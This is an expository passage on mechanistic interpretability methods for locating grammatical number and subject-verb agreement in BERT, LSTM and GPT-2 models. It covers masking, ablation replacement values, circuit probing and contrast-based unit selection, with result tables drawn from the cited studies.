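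Strongly positive and negative words stayed in the input for more layers than neutral words. Adjectives and nouns usually stayed too, while determiners, pronouns and punctuation could be removed completely. BERT also adds a marker at the start of each text and a separator at the end. Both could be removed from the input, but their hidden states were the most important of all. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can infer the markers' positions from other tokens, and then uses those positions to collect information about the sentence. The starting marker's importance is unsurprising, because the classification head reads its final hidden state.

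The question-answering experiment used a 24-layer BERT that marks the answer to a question in a passage. One question was where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage names a practice site and a hotel for each team: San Jose State and the San Jose Marriott for the Panthers, Stanford University and the Santa Clara Marriott for the Broncos. Exact erasure kept only the answer, dropping even the question. If "Stanford University" is the only text left, the model has little else to choose. DiffMask, averaged over the layers, kept the question, the references to practising and every place that could have been the answer. It dropped "Santa Clara Marriott" only when it could use the hidden states of layers 13–16.

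In the upper layers, the masks removed more than 95% of the tokens and the model still gave its original answer over 90% of the time. When BERT's original answer was wrong, DiffMask kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues take this to mean that BERT was still considering the correct answer. That is plausible, but those words might also have been needed for the wrong answer to score higher than the other candidates.

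### Why DiffMask is not a linguistic probe

DiffMask doesn't locate linguistic properties. It masks tokens or hidden states, so it can't identify which weights produce a prediction, and its training objective contains no linguistic labels. De Cao and colleagues used part-of-speech tags only afterwards, to average the results for categories such as adjectives and pronouns. If a sentiment model needs "dull" and not "the", we learn which words carry sentiment, but not whether the model has a category of adjectives, because a model that had learned a list of opinion words would produce the same averages.

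Later papers nevertheless group DiffMask with methods that do test for such categories. Bayazit and colleagues, for example, cite it alongside Cao and colleagues' subnetwork probe as work on "probing models for linguistic properties". That description fits the subnetwork probe much better than DiffMask. It would also fit a later study by two of the DiffMask researchers, which used the same kind of mask to look for grammatical number in a model that other researchers had already examined one unit at a time.

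### Two units that carry grammatical number

That model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It was trained to predict words in English Wikipedia text and has two layers of 650 units each. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested subject-verb agreement. Zeroing consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences for only two units, both in the second layer. Unit 776 mattered when the subject was plural, and unit 988 when it was singular.

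| Sentences | Whole model (%) | Without unit 776 (%) | Without unit 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets the guy" | 100 | – | – |
| "The boys near the car greet the guy" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets the guy" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. Tests on the Wikipedia sentences alone would have missed the role of unit 988, which is a good reason to test on controlled sentences as well as natural ones.

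To see how these units work, one needs the formula for an LSTM's memory. At word *t*, each unit updates its stored value *C* and produces an output *h*:

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*C̃*ₜ, and *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*C*ₜ).

Here *C̃*ₜ is the new value the unit could add. The three gates *f*, *i* and *o* lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of its previous value the unit keeps, how much of the new value it adds, and how much it passes on. To carry the grammatical number of "keys" past "cabinet", a unit needs *i* close to 1 at "keys", then *i* close to 0 and *f* close to 1 until the verb. The formula then reduces to *C*ₜ ≈ *C*ₜ₋₁, so the unit keeps the stored value. Lakretz and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 follow this pattern quite closely.

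They also found a likely reason. Another unit in the second layer, number 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, even when another verb comes between them. Its weights to the *f* gates of the two number units are exceptionally positive, and its weights to their *i* gates are exceptionally negative. For unit 776, the *f* gate weight is 8.1 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and the *i* gate weight is 16.2 below it. So while unit 1150 is active, it pushes the number units to keep what they have stored and not update it at new nouns. This analysis traces activations to particular weights, which most methods for reading or masking activations don't do. But Lakretz and colleagues inferred the role of these weights from their size and sign, and didn't test it by removing them.

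Other units in the network also encode grammatical number. The network could still handle easy sentences after losing any single unit, so Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988. The classifier was accurate for several words after the subject, but once an attractor appeared, it gave the attractor's number instead. They identified ten short-range units that store the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing these units hurt performance on easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten. The two long-range units, 776 and 988, are therefore necessary for agreement across an attractor, but not for agreement in general.

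### Flipping the verb with a learned mask

Units can work in groups, just as weights can, and the 1,300 units contain about 118 billion different groups of four. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched for groups by gradient descent in the same LSTM. They learned a mask *m* and a vector of replacement values *b*, and changed the hidden state to

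*ĥ* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *h* + *m* ⊙ *b*.

A value of 1 now means that the unit gets a new value, the reverse of DiffMask's convention. Instead of preserving the model's output, the search tries to reverse it. If the model prefers "are" to "is", training minimises

*p*("are" | *ĥ*) / *p*("is" | *ĥ*),

subject to a limit on how many units may change. An intervention succeeds when this ratio falls below 1. There is one mask and one set of values for singular sentences and another for plural ones, and each has to work for all the sentences of its kind.

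De Cao and colleagues tried changing the units only at the subject (single-step) and at every word before the verb (every-step). They used 11,000 generated sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. The revised paper that De Cao, Schmid and colleagues published in 2022 has noticeably different results from the 2021 version:

| Intervention | Measure | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
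| Single-step | Verbs flipped (%) | 88.8 | 91.5 |
| | Units changed | 5 | 5.7 |
| Every-step | Verbs flipped (%) | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| | Units changed | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Both versions support the main finding that changing fewer than six of 1,300 units flips about nine verbs in ten. The method also worked on five newly trained copies of the LSTM, flipping 88.7% of verbs with 4.7 units on average. However, the training and test sentences use the same 20 nouns and 15 verbs in a few fixed patterns, so it's unclear how well the learned values would work on ordinary text.

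The two versions differ more on which units matter. In the 2021 version, De Cao and colleagues repeated the search 25 times to see which units recurred, and the every-step search found both of Lakretz and colleagues' number units, 776 and 988. In the 2022 version, they repeated the search ten times, and the every-step search found units 79 and 776 every time but never 988. The 2022 single-step search found units 79, 93, 498 and 630 in all ten runs and unit 571 in eight, but unit 776 in only two and unit 988 in one.

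The locations of the units may explain why the two kinds of intervention give different results. The five most frequent single-step units are all in the first layer, which processes each word before the second layer does. Changing them at the subject probably alters the grammatical number that the second layer then stores. The every-step search can overwrite the stored number itself, so it makes sense that it finds unit 776.

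The search also penalises side effects, measured as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, averaged over all the words in a sentence. In the 2022 version, the divergence with the penalty was 0.035 for single-step interventions and 0.084 for every-step ones, compared with 0.034 and 0.131 without it. De Cao and colleagues conclude that the penalty has little effect, which suggests that the units are naturally specialised for number. Their conclusion is reasonable for single-step interventions, but the penalty reduced the side effects of every-step ones by more than a third.

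The average also makes the single-step intervention look better than it is. A change at the subject can't affect predictions the LSTM has already made, so the words it has already predicted add zeros to the average. Since the sentences all come from a few templates, a low average is weak evidence that the units do nothing else. Unit 79 might matter for questions or lists, which the templates don't contain.

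### Control without exclusive storage

The single-step results are evidence against grammatical number being stored in the units that flip the verb. After the intervention at the subject, the activations of the changed units soon return almost to their original values, yet the verb several words later is still wrong, so some other part of the network must have carried the altered number. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units they found set up the memory, while other units or the stored values *C* hold it. This is quite possible, since their intervention overwrites *h* but not *C*.

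A unit could even flip the verb without encoding number. Interventions at every step include the last word before the verb, where the second layer feeds directly into the scores for the next word. If a unit happened to have large positive weights to "is" and large negative ones to "are", forcing it to a high value would favour "is", whatever the unit normally responds to. Lakretz and colleagues found independent evidence that unit 776 tracks number by recording its activity and by removing it.

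The learned values are another reason for caution. An LSTM's output *h* always lies between −1 and 1, and most of the learned values are close to one of these limits. In singular sentences, the every-step intervention sets unit 776 to −0.99, which fits Lakretz and colleagues' finding that the unit becomes negative after a plural subject. In plural sentences, the intervention sets it to +0.99. But their description suggests that the unit stores a value only when the subject is plural, so it should be near zero after a singular subject. The intervention therefore seems to push the unit far past the value that an ordinary singular sentence would produce.

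*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns about this kind of change. It finds that many common interventions produce activations outside the model's normal range. Some of these are harmless, but others activate pathways that normally play no part in the behaviour and make a false explanation look correct. A useful check would be to use only replacement values that the units take in real sentences. If copying the value of unit 776 from a singular sentence into a plural one also flipped the verb, the evidence for the unit's normal role would be much stronger.

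### What to put in place of a removed activation

Researchers who want to remove information, rather than replace it with something false, also have to choose a value for the masked unit. Zero may not be neutral. Suppose a unit is at 2 after singular subjects and 4 after plural ones, and the next layer treats higher values as more plural. Setting the unit to zero then makes the subject look more singular than any real singular subject.

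In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing adds misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures how much the model relied on the original activation. The main options are:

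- **Zero** is simple, but may be far from anything the unit normally does.
- **The mean** over many inputs would be 3 in the example, if singular and plural subjects are equally common. This is neutral on average, but the unit never actually takes that value.
- **A resampled value** comes from another, randomly chosen input. It is realistic, but it can easily carry the wrong number.
- **A counterfactual value** comes from a matched input, such as "The key to the cabinet" for "The keys to the cabinet". The rest of the sentence stays consistent, but someone has to construct the pairs.
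- **An optimal constant** is the single value that does the least harm on average.

Li and Janson propose the last of these. If *M*(*X*, *a*) is the model's output on input *X* when the component has the value *a*, they choose

*a*\* = argminₐ E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))],

where *L* measures the difference from the model's original output. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any extra harm from using zero, the mean or a resampled value must therefore come from spoofing.

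The replacement values caused a lot of extra harm. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". They removed each attention head and MLP block in turn. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of the loss with a resampled value and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. Nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore caused by using zero as the replacement. The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. The ranking from the optimal constant had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual values, compared with 0.590 for the ranking from zero.

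The same problem affects searches for sufficient parts of a model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that with zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. This is likely because an irrelevant component can look necessary when it adds a constant to the residual stream that later layers depend on.

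This also affects the interpretation of Lakretz and colleagues' results. If unit 776 is near zero after a singular subject, setting it to zero after a plural one both removes the number information and makes the subject look singular. This would explain why the ablation hurt only plural sentences, since it changed almost nothing in singular ones. The results still show that the unit matters, but spoofing probably caused some of the fall in accuracy from 92% to 48%.

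A learned replacement value can itself contain the answer. When De Cao and colleagues fitted DiffMask to one text at a time, it masked every hidden state at every layer, because the replacement vector could learn to produce the right output for that text by itself. Sharing the vector across many texts prevents this only if the texts have different answers. If a researcher tested agreement using only plural subjects, the optimal constant for a unit that encodes number would be its plural value, and the unit would appear unimportant. The data should therefore contain equal numbers of singular and plural subjects.

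What the replacement value is trained to do also matters. Li and Janson's constant minimises the damage to the model's predictions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models, uses a similar constant, which starts at the mean and is adjusted by up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The values in *Sparse Interventions* instead maximise a specific error. In Li and Janson's terms they are deliberate spoofing, so their success can't show that the model needs the units they replace.

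Searches over weights rarely make the choice of replacement value explicit, because they set masked weights to zero. Zeroing a neuron's row of *W*_out has the same effect as zeroing the neuron, so it carries the same risks of spoofing. An easy remedy is to multiply the row by the neuron's average activation and add the result to the block's constant output term before removing the row. Later layers then still receive the neuron's average contribution, so any remaining damage is better evidence that the model depended on what the neuron computed.

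## Finding the weights a property depends on by removing them

Imagine a model that chooses the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" only if part C works and at least one of parts A and B works:

correct verb = C and (A or B).

For example, C could be the weights that detect that "keys" is plural, and A and B could be two attention heads that each carry this information to the end of the phrase. The model also uses C for other tasks, such as choosing between "itself" and "themselves". The table shows what the model can do when only some of the parts remain.

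| Parts that remain | Agreement | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | right | right |
| A and C | right | right |
| B and C | right | right |
| C | wrong | right |
| A and B | wrong | wrong |
| A, B or nothing | wrong | wrong |

A search for the smallest subnetwork that gets the verb right returns either C with A or C with B, depending on accidents such as the starting values. It never returns all three parts, because keeping the spare head would increase the penalty on kept weights without helping to get the verb right.

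A search for the smallest removal that breaks agreement returns C, because breaking agreement through the heads would require removing both A and B. If the search must also leave the other tasks intact, it can't remove C, which those tasks need, so it returns A and B.

All three searches work as intended, but their results support different claims:

| Set of parts | Sufficient | Necessary | Specific |
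|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| A and B | no | yes | yes |
| A | no | no | no |

No set is sufficient, necessary and specific. A sufficient set must include C, and removing C breaks the other tasks too. So if researchers can't find a set of weights with all three properties, the model may not have one. In the first row, removing A and C together breaks agreement, but only because of C, so this test doesn't show that the model needs A.

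Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe such cases with logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output keeps every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest removal that breaks the output takes every input to an OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. By their analysis, masks that researchers train to preserve a model's output recover only part of an OR gate. One remedy is to also start with a broken model and restore parts of it. If heads A and B are both broken and C is intact, restoring either A or B fixes the verb, so both show an effect.

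Real models are less clear-cut, because heads and MLP blocks add numbers to the residual stream. Suppose heads A and B each raise the score of "are" over "is" by 2. If nothing else affects the choice, removing one head halves the margin, but the model still picks the right verb. If an attractor lowers the score by 3, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and removing either head makes it −1. The model therefore needs only one of the two heads in easy sentences, but both in hard ones. Researchers who test only easy sentences and count only correct verbs would miss these heads.

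*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example in a small two-layer transformer that learned agreement from template sentences. In three training runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%. In a fourth run, blocking the second layer wasn't enough to break agreement because some of the information travelled through the first layer, but blocking both layers was.

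### Inverted masks

Csordás and colleagues test whether a network needs the weights a mask has found by inverting the mask, so that the network keeps only the weights the mask removed. They tried this on networks that receive four two-digit numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and output the last two digits of *a* + *b* and of *c* + *d*. Each sum has its own inputs and outputs. After training a network on both sums, they froze it and trained one mask for each sum. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 1%.

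| Network | Weights that remain | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 |
| | Inverse of that mask | 20 | 94 |
| | Mask for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 |
| | Inverse of that mask | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM | Mask for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 |
| | Inverse of that mask | 2 | 100 |
| | Mask for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 |
| | Inverse of that mask | 99 | 2 |

In the LSTM, the weights for each sum are sufficient, necessary and specific. If the LSTM had a complete spare set of weights for *a* + *b*, the inverted mask would have kept it and accuracy would have stayed high. In the feedforward network, accuracy was still about 20% after the removal, though it varied widely between runs. The mask therefore probably missed some weights that contribute to the sum. The results also show that the networks learned the same operation twice instead of reusing one set of weights for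 both sums.

This outcome is unusually clear because the two sums share almost nothing. Csordás and colleagues say that inverting a mask works only when the two tasks share no weights. In the model with parts A, B and C, a mask for agreement keeps C, which the other tasks also use, so the inverted mask removes C and breaks those tasks. The whole subnetwork would then look unspecific, even though A serves only agreement. Language tasks all use the same embeddings and output vocabulary, so some overlap is likely. When Csordás and colleagues had one network add and multiply through the same inputs and outputs, the masks for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers.

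For image classifiers, they trained a mask on photographs from nine of ten classes, rather than training it on one class and inverting it, and then tested it on all ten. The same approach would find A and B in the imaginary model, since a mask trained on everything except agreement keeps C and drops both heads. They also trained a control mask on all ten classes to avoid counting weights that serve no class. Accuracy fell sharply for the omitted class and only slightly for the others. Without the weights for airplanes, for instance, the classifier labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

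Leaving agreement out of English text is much harder than leaving airplanes out of a photo collection. A researcher could ignore the model's errors on verbs that have to agree, but weights that track number would still help the model predict words like "these" and "themselves", so the search would tend to keep them.

### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, search for the weights that compute a particular value inside a model, such as the number of the subject. They search one attention or MLP block at a time, without a classification head:

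1. Run the model on the beginnings of sentences, each with a label for a singular or plural subject.
2. Apply a neuron mask to the chosen block and record *u*, the vector that the block adds to the residual stream at the last token.
3. Train the mask by continuous sparsification so that vectors with the same label point in similar directions and vectors with different labels don't.
4. Test on new sentences whether the direction of *u* reveals the label.
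5. Remove the selected neurons from the full model and check whether it still chooses the right verb.

The loss in step 3 is

−(1/*b*) Σᵢ [Σⱼ *e*^cos(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ) / Σₖ *e*^cos(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₖ)] + λ Σ *m*ₙ,

where *b* is the number of sentences in the batch, *j* covers the sentences with the same label as sentence *i*, *k* covers the whole batch, and the last term is the price of keeping neurons. (The published formula has cosine distance in the exponent, but pulling similar cases together requires cosine similarity, as here.) With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the fraction in brackets is about 0.5 if the vectors are unrelated to the labels. If all the singular vectors point one way and all the plural ones point the opposite way, it is *e*/(*e* + *e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.88.

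The test in step 4 leaves little room for learning. Lepori and colleagues pick one singular and one plural example at random and give every new sentence the label of the example whose vector is closer to its own. This works only if the block's outputs already form separate singular and plural groups.

They first tried the method on small transformers that do arithmetic, where they could work out which values the model needs. One model computes (*a*² + *b*) mod 113, the remainder after dividing by 113, which requires *a*² but not *b*². A linear probe still read *b*² from the activations with 100% accuracy, because anything that preserves *b* also determines its square. Circuit probing scored 54.9% for *b*², close to the 50% expected from a block that only preserved *b*, since two different numbers share each square modulo 113.

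However, removing the neurons selected for *b*² also destroyed the model's accuracy. A loss of accuracy after removing weights is therefore poor evidence that those weights compute the value they were selected for. Lepori and colleagues ignore this removal because the *b*² circuit had already failed the nearest-neighbour test.

A second experiment tested specificity. One model learned two tasks that both use a value computed from *a*. Task 1 also uses a value computed from *b*, and task 2 uses one computed from *c*. The value from *a* plays the same role as part C in the imaginary model. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

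| Removed circuit | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value from *a*, found on task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Value from *a*, found on task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Value from *b* | 3.2 | 28.1 |
| Value from *c* | 48 | 4.8 |

Removing the circuit for *a* ruined both tasks, as expected. Removing the circuit for *b* or *c* hurt its own task most but also did a lot of damage to the other. Lepori and colleagues got even this much separation only after looking at where the circuits lay. Those for *b* and *c* overlapped almost completely in the matrix that produces the attention block's output, so the team removed weights only from the matrix where the two differed. For comparison, they erased the same values from the activations with amnesic probing, which left every score below 5% and so didn't separate the tasks.

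### Agreement and reflexives in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues then looked for grammatical number in GPT-2. They trained masks on 2,000 sentence beginnings with one distractor noun, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and tested on sentences with one or two distractors. For subject-verb agreement, they compared the scores of "is" and "are". For reflexives, which must match the noun they refer to, they compared "himself" and "herself" with "themselves".

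In GPT-2 small, the largest effect for both came from the attention block in layer 6 (counting from 0). Removing the circuit for either one substantially reduced accuracy, including on sentences with two distractors, which the search had not used. As a control, removing five random sets of the same number of neurons from the rest of the block did no harm. Most other attention blocks also contained neurons whose output revealed the number of the subject, but removing them mattered less. The nearest-neighbour test alone would therefore have identified many places that the model hardly depends on.

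The circuits for agreement and reflexives overlapped very little, even though they were in the same block. This surprised Lepori and colleagues, since both tasks depend on the number of an earlier noun. The model may handle the tasks separately, or each search may have found a different subset of interchangeable neurons. Masks trained from different random seeds can differ a lot even when the target is the same, so low overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

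Nearest-neighbour accuracy also rises in the MLP blocks after layer 6, but this is less convincing evidence for that layer's role. Lepori and colleagues suggest that attention in layer 6 brings the subject's number to the last token, since MLP blocks can't move information between tokens. But their linear probes could already decode the number almost perfectly in early layers, so layer 6 more likely puts the information into a form that later blocks can use, or strengthens an existing signal.

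They also ran the search on the number of the distractor noun, to find weights the model uses to recognise whether any noun is singular or plural. In GPT-2 small, these were in the MLP block of layer 0. Removing them reduced subject-verb agreement almost to chance, although the search had never used the subject's number. These weights resemble part C, because the model needs them before it can match a verb to a noun. The weights in layer 6 are closer to what linguists mean by agreement, since they help carry the number of the right noun to the verb.

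There is little evidence that the layer 6 circuit is specific. Lepori and colleagues list the 15 most likely next tokens for two sentence beginnings. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the full model's list includes "are". Removing the circuit replaces "are" with "is", but the list still contains sensible continuations such as "who" and "said". This rules out total collapse in two cases. Scores on ordinary text and other grammatical tests would be much more informative.

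In GPT-2 medium, removing the circuit found in layer 7's attention block had the largest effect on reflexives. No single block had a substantial effect on agreement, though removing the circuits in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18 caused small drops. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks redundantly compute the subject's number, but a search confined to one block can't confirm this. Removing the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together would be a simple test, although other blocks may hold further copies. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that no agreement circuit exists, and Lepori and colleagues warn against using their method to show that a model doesn't compute something.

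### Removing facts while protecting other abilities

Circuit probing looks for neurons that compute a value and then measures the effect of removing them. Bayazit and colleagues use the effect of removal in the search itself. They look for the weights GPT-2 needs to express certain facts, such as "A house is a building". They don't study grammar, but their method could be adapted to it.

Let *m* mark the weights to remove, so that the remaining model uses the weights φ ⊙ (1 − *m*). The search minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

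- **Suppression**: KL(uniform ‖ remaining model) on the target facts. This is lowest when the remaining model gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability of completing the fact.
- **Maintenance of facts**: KL(original model ‖ remaining model) on other facts.
- **Maintenance of language**: the same divergence on ordinary text from Wikipedia.
- **Sparsity**: the average probability that a weight belongs to the removed set.

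Bayazit and colleagues searched only the upper half of the layers. They targeted seven small sets of facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and three from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. No control fact mentioned anything that appeared in the target facts.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The table shows how much perplexity rose in GPT-2 small for the WordNet sets. Before any weights were removed, perplexity was 162.4 for the target facts, 73.2 for the control facts and 37.7 for ordinary text.

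| Removed weights | Share removed (%) | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask over weights | 1.4 | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4 | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 4.7 | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7 | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The masks over single weights are necessary and fairly specific by this measure. The neuron masks suppress the target facts even more, but they harm the control facts more than random removal does. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that individual neurons contribute to many facts at once, so a search over neurons can't separate those facts. If that's also true of grammar, the neuron masks used in circuit probing may be too coarse to isolate agreement.

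Removing random weights is a fair baseline for testing whether the target facts depend on the weights a learned mask removes. It is much easier to beat when testing whether the removal affects only those facts, because only the learned mask was trained to preserve control facts. Tests outside the training data are more convincing. Bayazit and colleagues rephrased the facts in 20 new ways, and the weight masks still suppressed the targets without much harm to the controls, so it is unlikely that the masks had only disabled one sentence template.

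They also tested whether the model could relearn the facts. They removed the weights for facts relevant to 363 multiple-choice questions, then trained the remaining model on other questions of the same kind. When they trained only an output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 points lower than for the full model, compared with 3.2 points after random removal. When they trained all the weights, the gap was only 3.6 points. So the removal makes the facts hard to express, but further training can apparently restore or replace much of what was removed.

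### What happens without each loss

Bayazit and colleagues dropped the losses one at a time to find out which ones the search needs. The table shows the average rise in perplexity for three sets of facts.

| Search | Share removed (%) | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 1.4 | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| No suppression | 0.5 | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| No maintenance of language | 0.8 | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |
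| No maintenance of facts | 0.2 | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |

They didn't test a search without the sparsity loss, because the mask then stays at about its initial size.

The last row of the table shows the search run without the control facts. Removing the weights it found also ruined the model's ability to complete other facts, so the search had found something like C in place of A and B. It removed only a seventh as many weights as the search with control facts and raised perplexity on the targets 56 times as much, so it would look like the better result if judged by those two measures alone.

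Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.2, which was too little to reveal this loss. Most words in a Wikipedia article don't depend on completing a short statement of fact, so average perplexity barely changes when the model loses that ability. A researcher who removed weights for agreement and checked only perplexity on ordinary text could similarly miss the loss of all number marking.

### Control data for a grammatical version

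A search for agreement weights would need a different suppression loss. Making every word equally likely after "The keys to the cabinet" would destroy the model's knowledge that a verb can come next, along with its knowledge of which form to use. A better target is

[log *p*("are") − log *p*("is")]²,

which is lowest when the model has no preference between the two forms. Training the model to prefer "is" after plural subjects and "are" after singular ones would be a mistake, because a model that always chooses the wrong number still needs to know the right one. The sentences should include equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, with attractors that sometimes match the subject and sometimes don't. A maintenance loss at the same position should preserve the probabilities of all the other words, and the combined probability of "is" and "are".

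The search would also need to protect other grammatical abilities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) includes several suitable tests. In one, the model must continue "The heroine went home because" with "she", which requires a match in gender but not in number. Any search for agreement weights could protect this ability. The wug test, in which the model must give the singular or plural of an invented noun, and tests of reflexives belong in the control data only if the target is subject-verb agreement and not grammatical number in general.

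Agreement without an attractor is another useful control. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the units that carried number past an attractor weren't necessary for sentences without one. Preserving performance on these easier sentences would direct the search towards weights for long-distance agreement. Without that constraint, the search would probably find weights used for both kinds of sentence.

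Researchers should keep some grammatical tests out of the search's training data, whichever abilities the search protects. A maintenance loss covers only the abilities the researcher thought to include, and a mask over millions of weights could preserve performance on the training sentences while damaging it on similar ones.

Another control would test whether the search can isolate an arbitrary set of sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who looked for units instead of weights, took 1,000 grammatical sentences, relabelled half of them as ungrammatical and paired them up, so the labels no longer reflected grammar. A similar check for removal would divide agreement sentences at random, then suppress the verb choice in one half and protect it in the other. If the mask worked on its training sentences, the search would be able to separate sentences with no linguistic difference between them.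 A mask for a real property should also work on new sentences, but a random division has no pattern that would carry over to them.

### Attention heads from a language of brackets

The searches above choose weights by testing them on the ability in question. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) instead chose attention heads before the model had seen any natural language. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters for 500 steps on strings of brackets, then for 10,000 steps on English web text. Each opening bracket had a matching closing one, but pairs of different types could cross, as in "( [ { ] ) }". Matching brackets can be far apart, like a subject and its verb.

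After the bracket training, they searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved the model's predictions on brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and removed the other half, replacing each removed head's output with its average. They compared the remaining subnetwork with its complement and with random sets of the same number of heads.

The subnetwork predicted English text better than the complement or the random sets did, and was more accurate on BLiMP. The difference from the random sets was significant (p far below 0.001). The complement's poor performance shows that removing the bracket heads does more harm than removing a typical half of the heads. This is better evidence than a successful mask trained on English would be, because the search used no English data and so couldn't have created the English ability itself.

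The subnetwork still did worse than the full model, so the bracket heads alone aren't sufficient to match it. They also aren't specific to brackets, since they make up half of all heads and removing them harms ordinary text prediction too.

Hu, Petty and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork mostly implements syntax, because keeping only its heads reduced accuracy on morphology (word forms) more than on syntax and semantics. But BLiMP classifies subject-verb agreement as morphology, along with the agreement of reflexives and of words like "these". The category with the largest drop therefore includes the dependency most like matching brackets. Separate scores for agreement with and without attractors would show whether the removed heads handle word endings or the link between subject and verb.

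The bracket heads may also matter for reasons unrelated to brackets. Some heads could be more important because of their position in the network, whatever the model trains on first, and completely random sets don't control for this. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer would be a better comparison. Hu, Petty and colleagues also trained models on random strings before English, and those models were worse at predicting English than models with no preliminary training. If heads selected after training on random strings were just as important for English, the crossing brackets would explain little of the result.

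## Locating syntax in current models by contrast and intervention

Training a mask on a model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, and each new penalty or starting value requires another run. Another method uses less compute because it involves no training. Researchers run the model on both sentences of many minimal pairs, score each unit by how differently it responds to the two, and remove the highest-scoring units to see whether the model gets worse at grammar.

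Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for seven models and all 67 English phenomena in BLiMP. They borrowed the approach from neuroscience, where researchers look for brain regions that process faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. Their method locates units in the residual stream:

1. Run the model on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon, and record every unit at the last token.
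2. Take the absolute value of each activation.
3. For each unit, compute Welch's *t*, which is (*M*_g − *M*_u) / √(*s*_g²/*n* + *s*_u²/*n*). *M*_g and *M*_u are the averages for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, *s*_g and *s*_u are the standard deviations, and *n* is the number of sentences of each kind.
4. Select the 1% of units with the highest *t*.

Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on 500 grammatical sentences and 1.8 on 500 ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each set. Then *t* is 0.2/0.032, or about 6.3, so even a small difference gives a high score if it is consistent.

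Because the score uses absolute values, it can miss units that a linear probe would find easily. A unit that is near +3 after grammatical sentences and near −3 after ungrammatical ones has a *t* of about zero. The score also isn't designed to find grammatical number. The subject is plural in both "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old", so a unit that only encodes the subject's number will have about the same value in both. In pairs like this, the highest-scoring units respond to the mismatch.

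To check whether the selection depended on particular sentences, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and ran the search on each half. Between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same in both halves, depending on the phenomenon. Two random selections would share about 1%, and the selections in the control with relabelled grammatical sentences shared 1.03%. The high overlap therefore isn't due to a few units with unusually large or erratic activations.

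However, both halves of a BLiMP dataset use the same templates, so a unit that responds to a quirk of the template would also appear in both halves. More convincing evidence comes from subject-verb agreement, where the units overlapped with those found using three other collections, including Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. Across all the comparisons between collections, the overlap was significantly above chance (p = 0.03).

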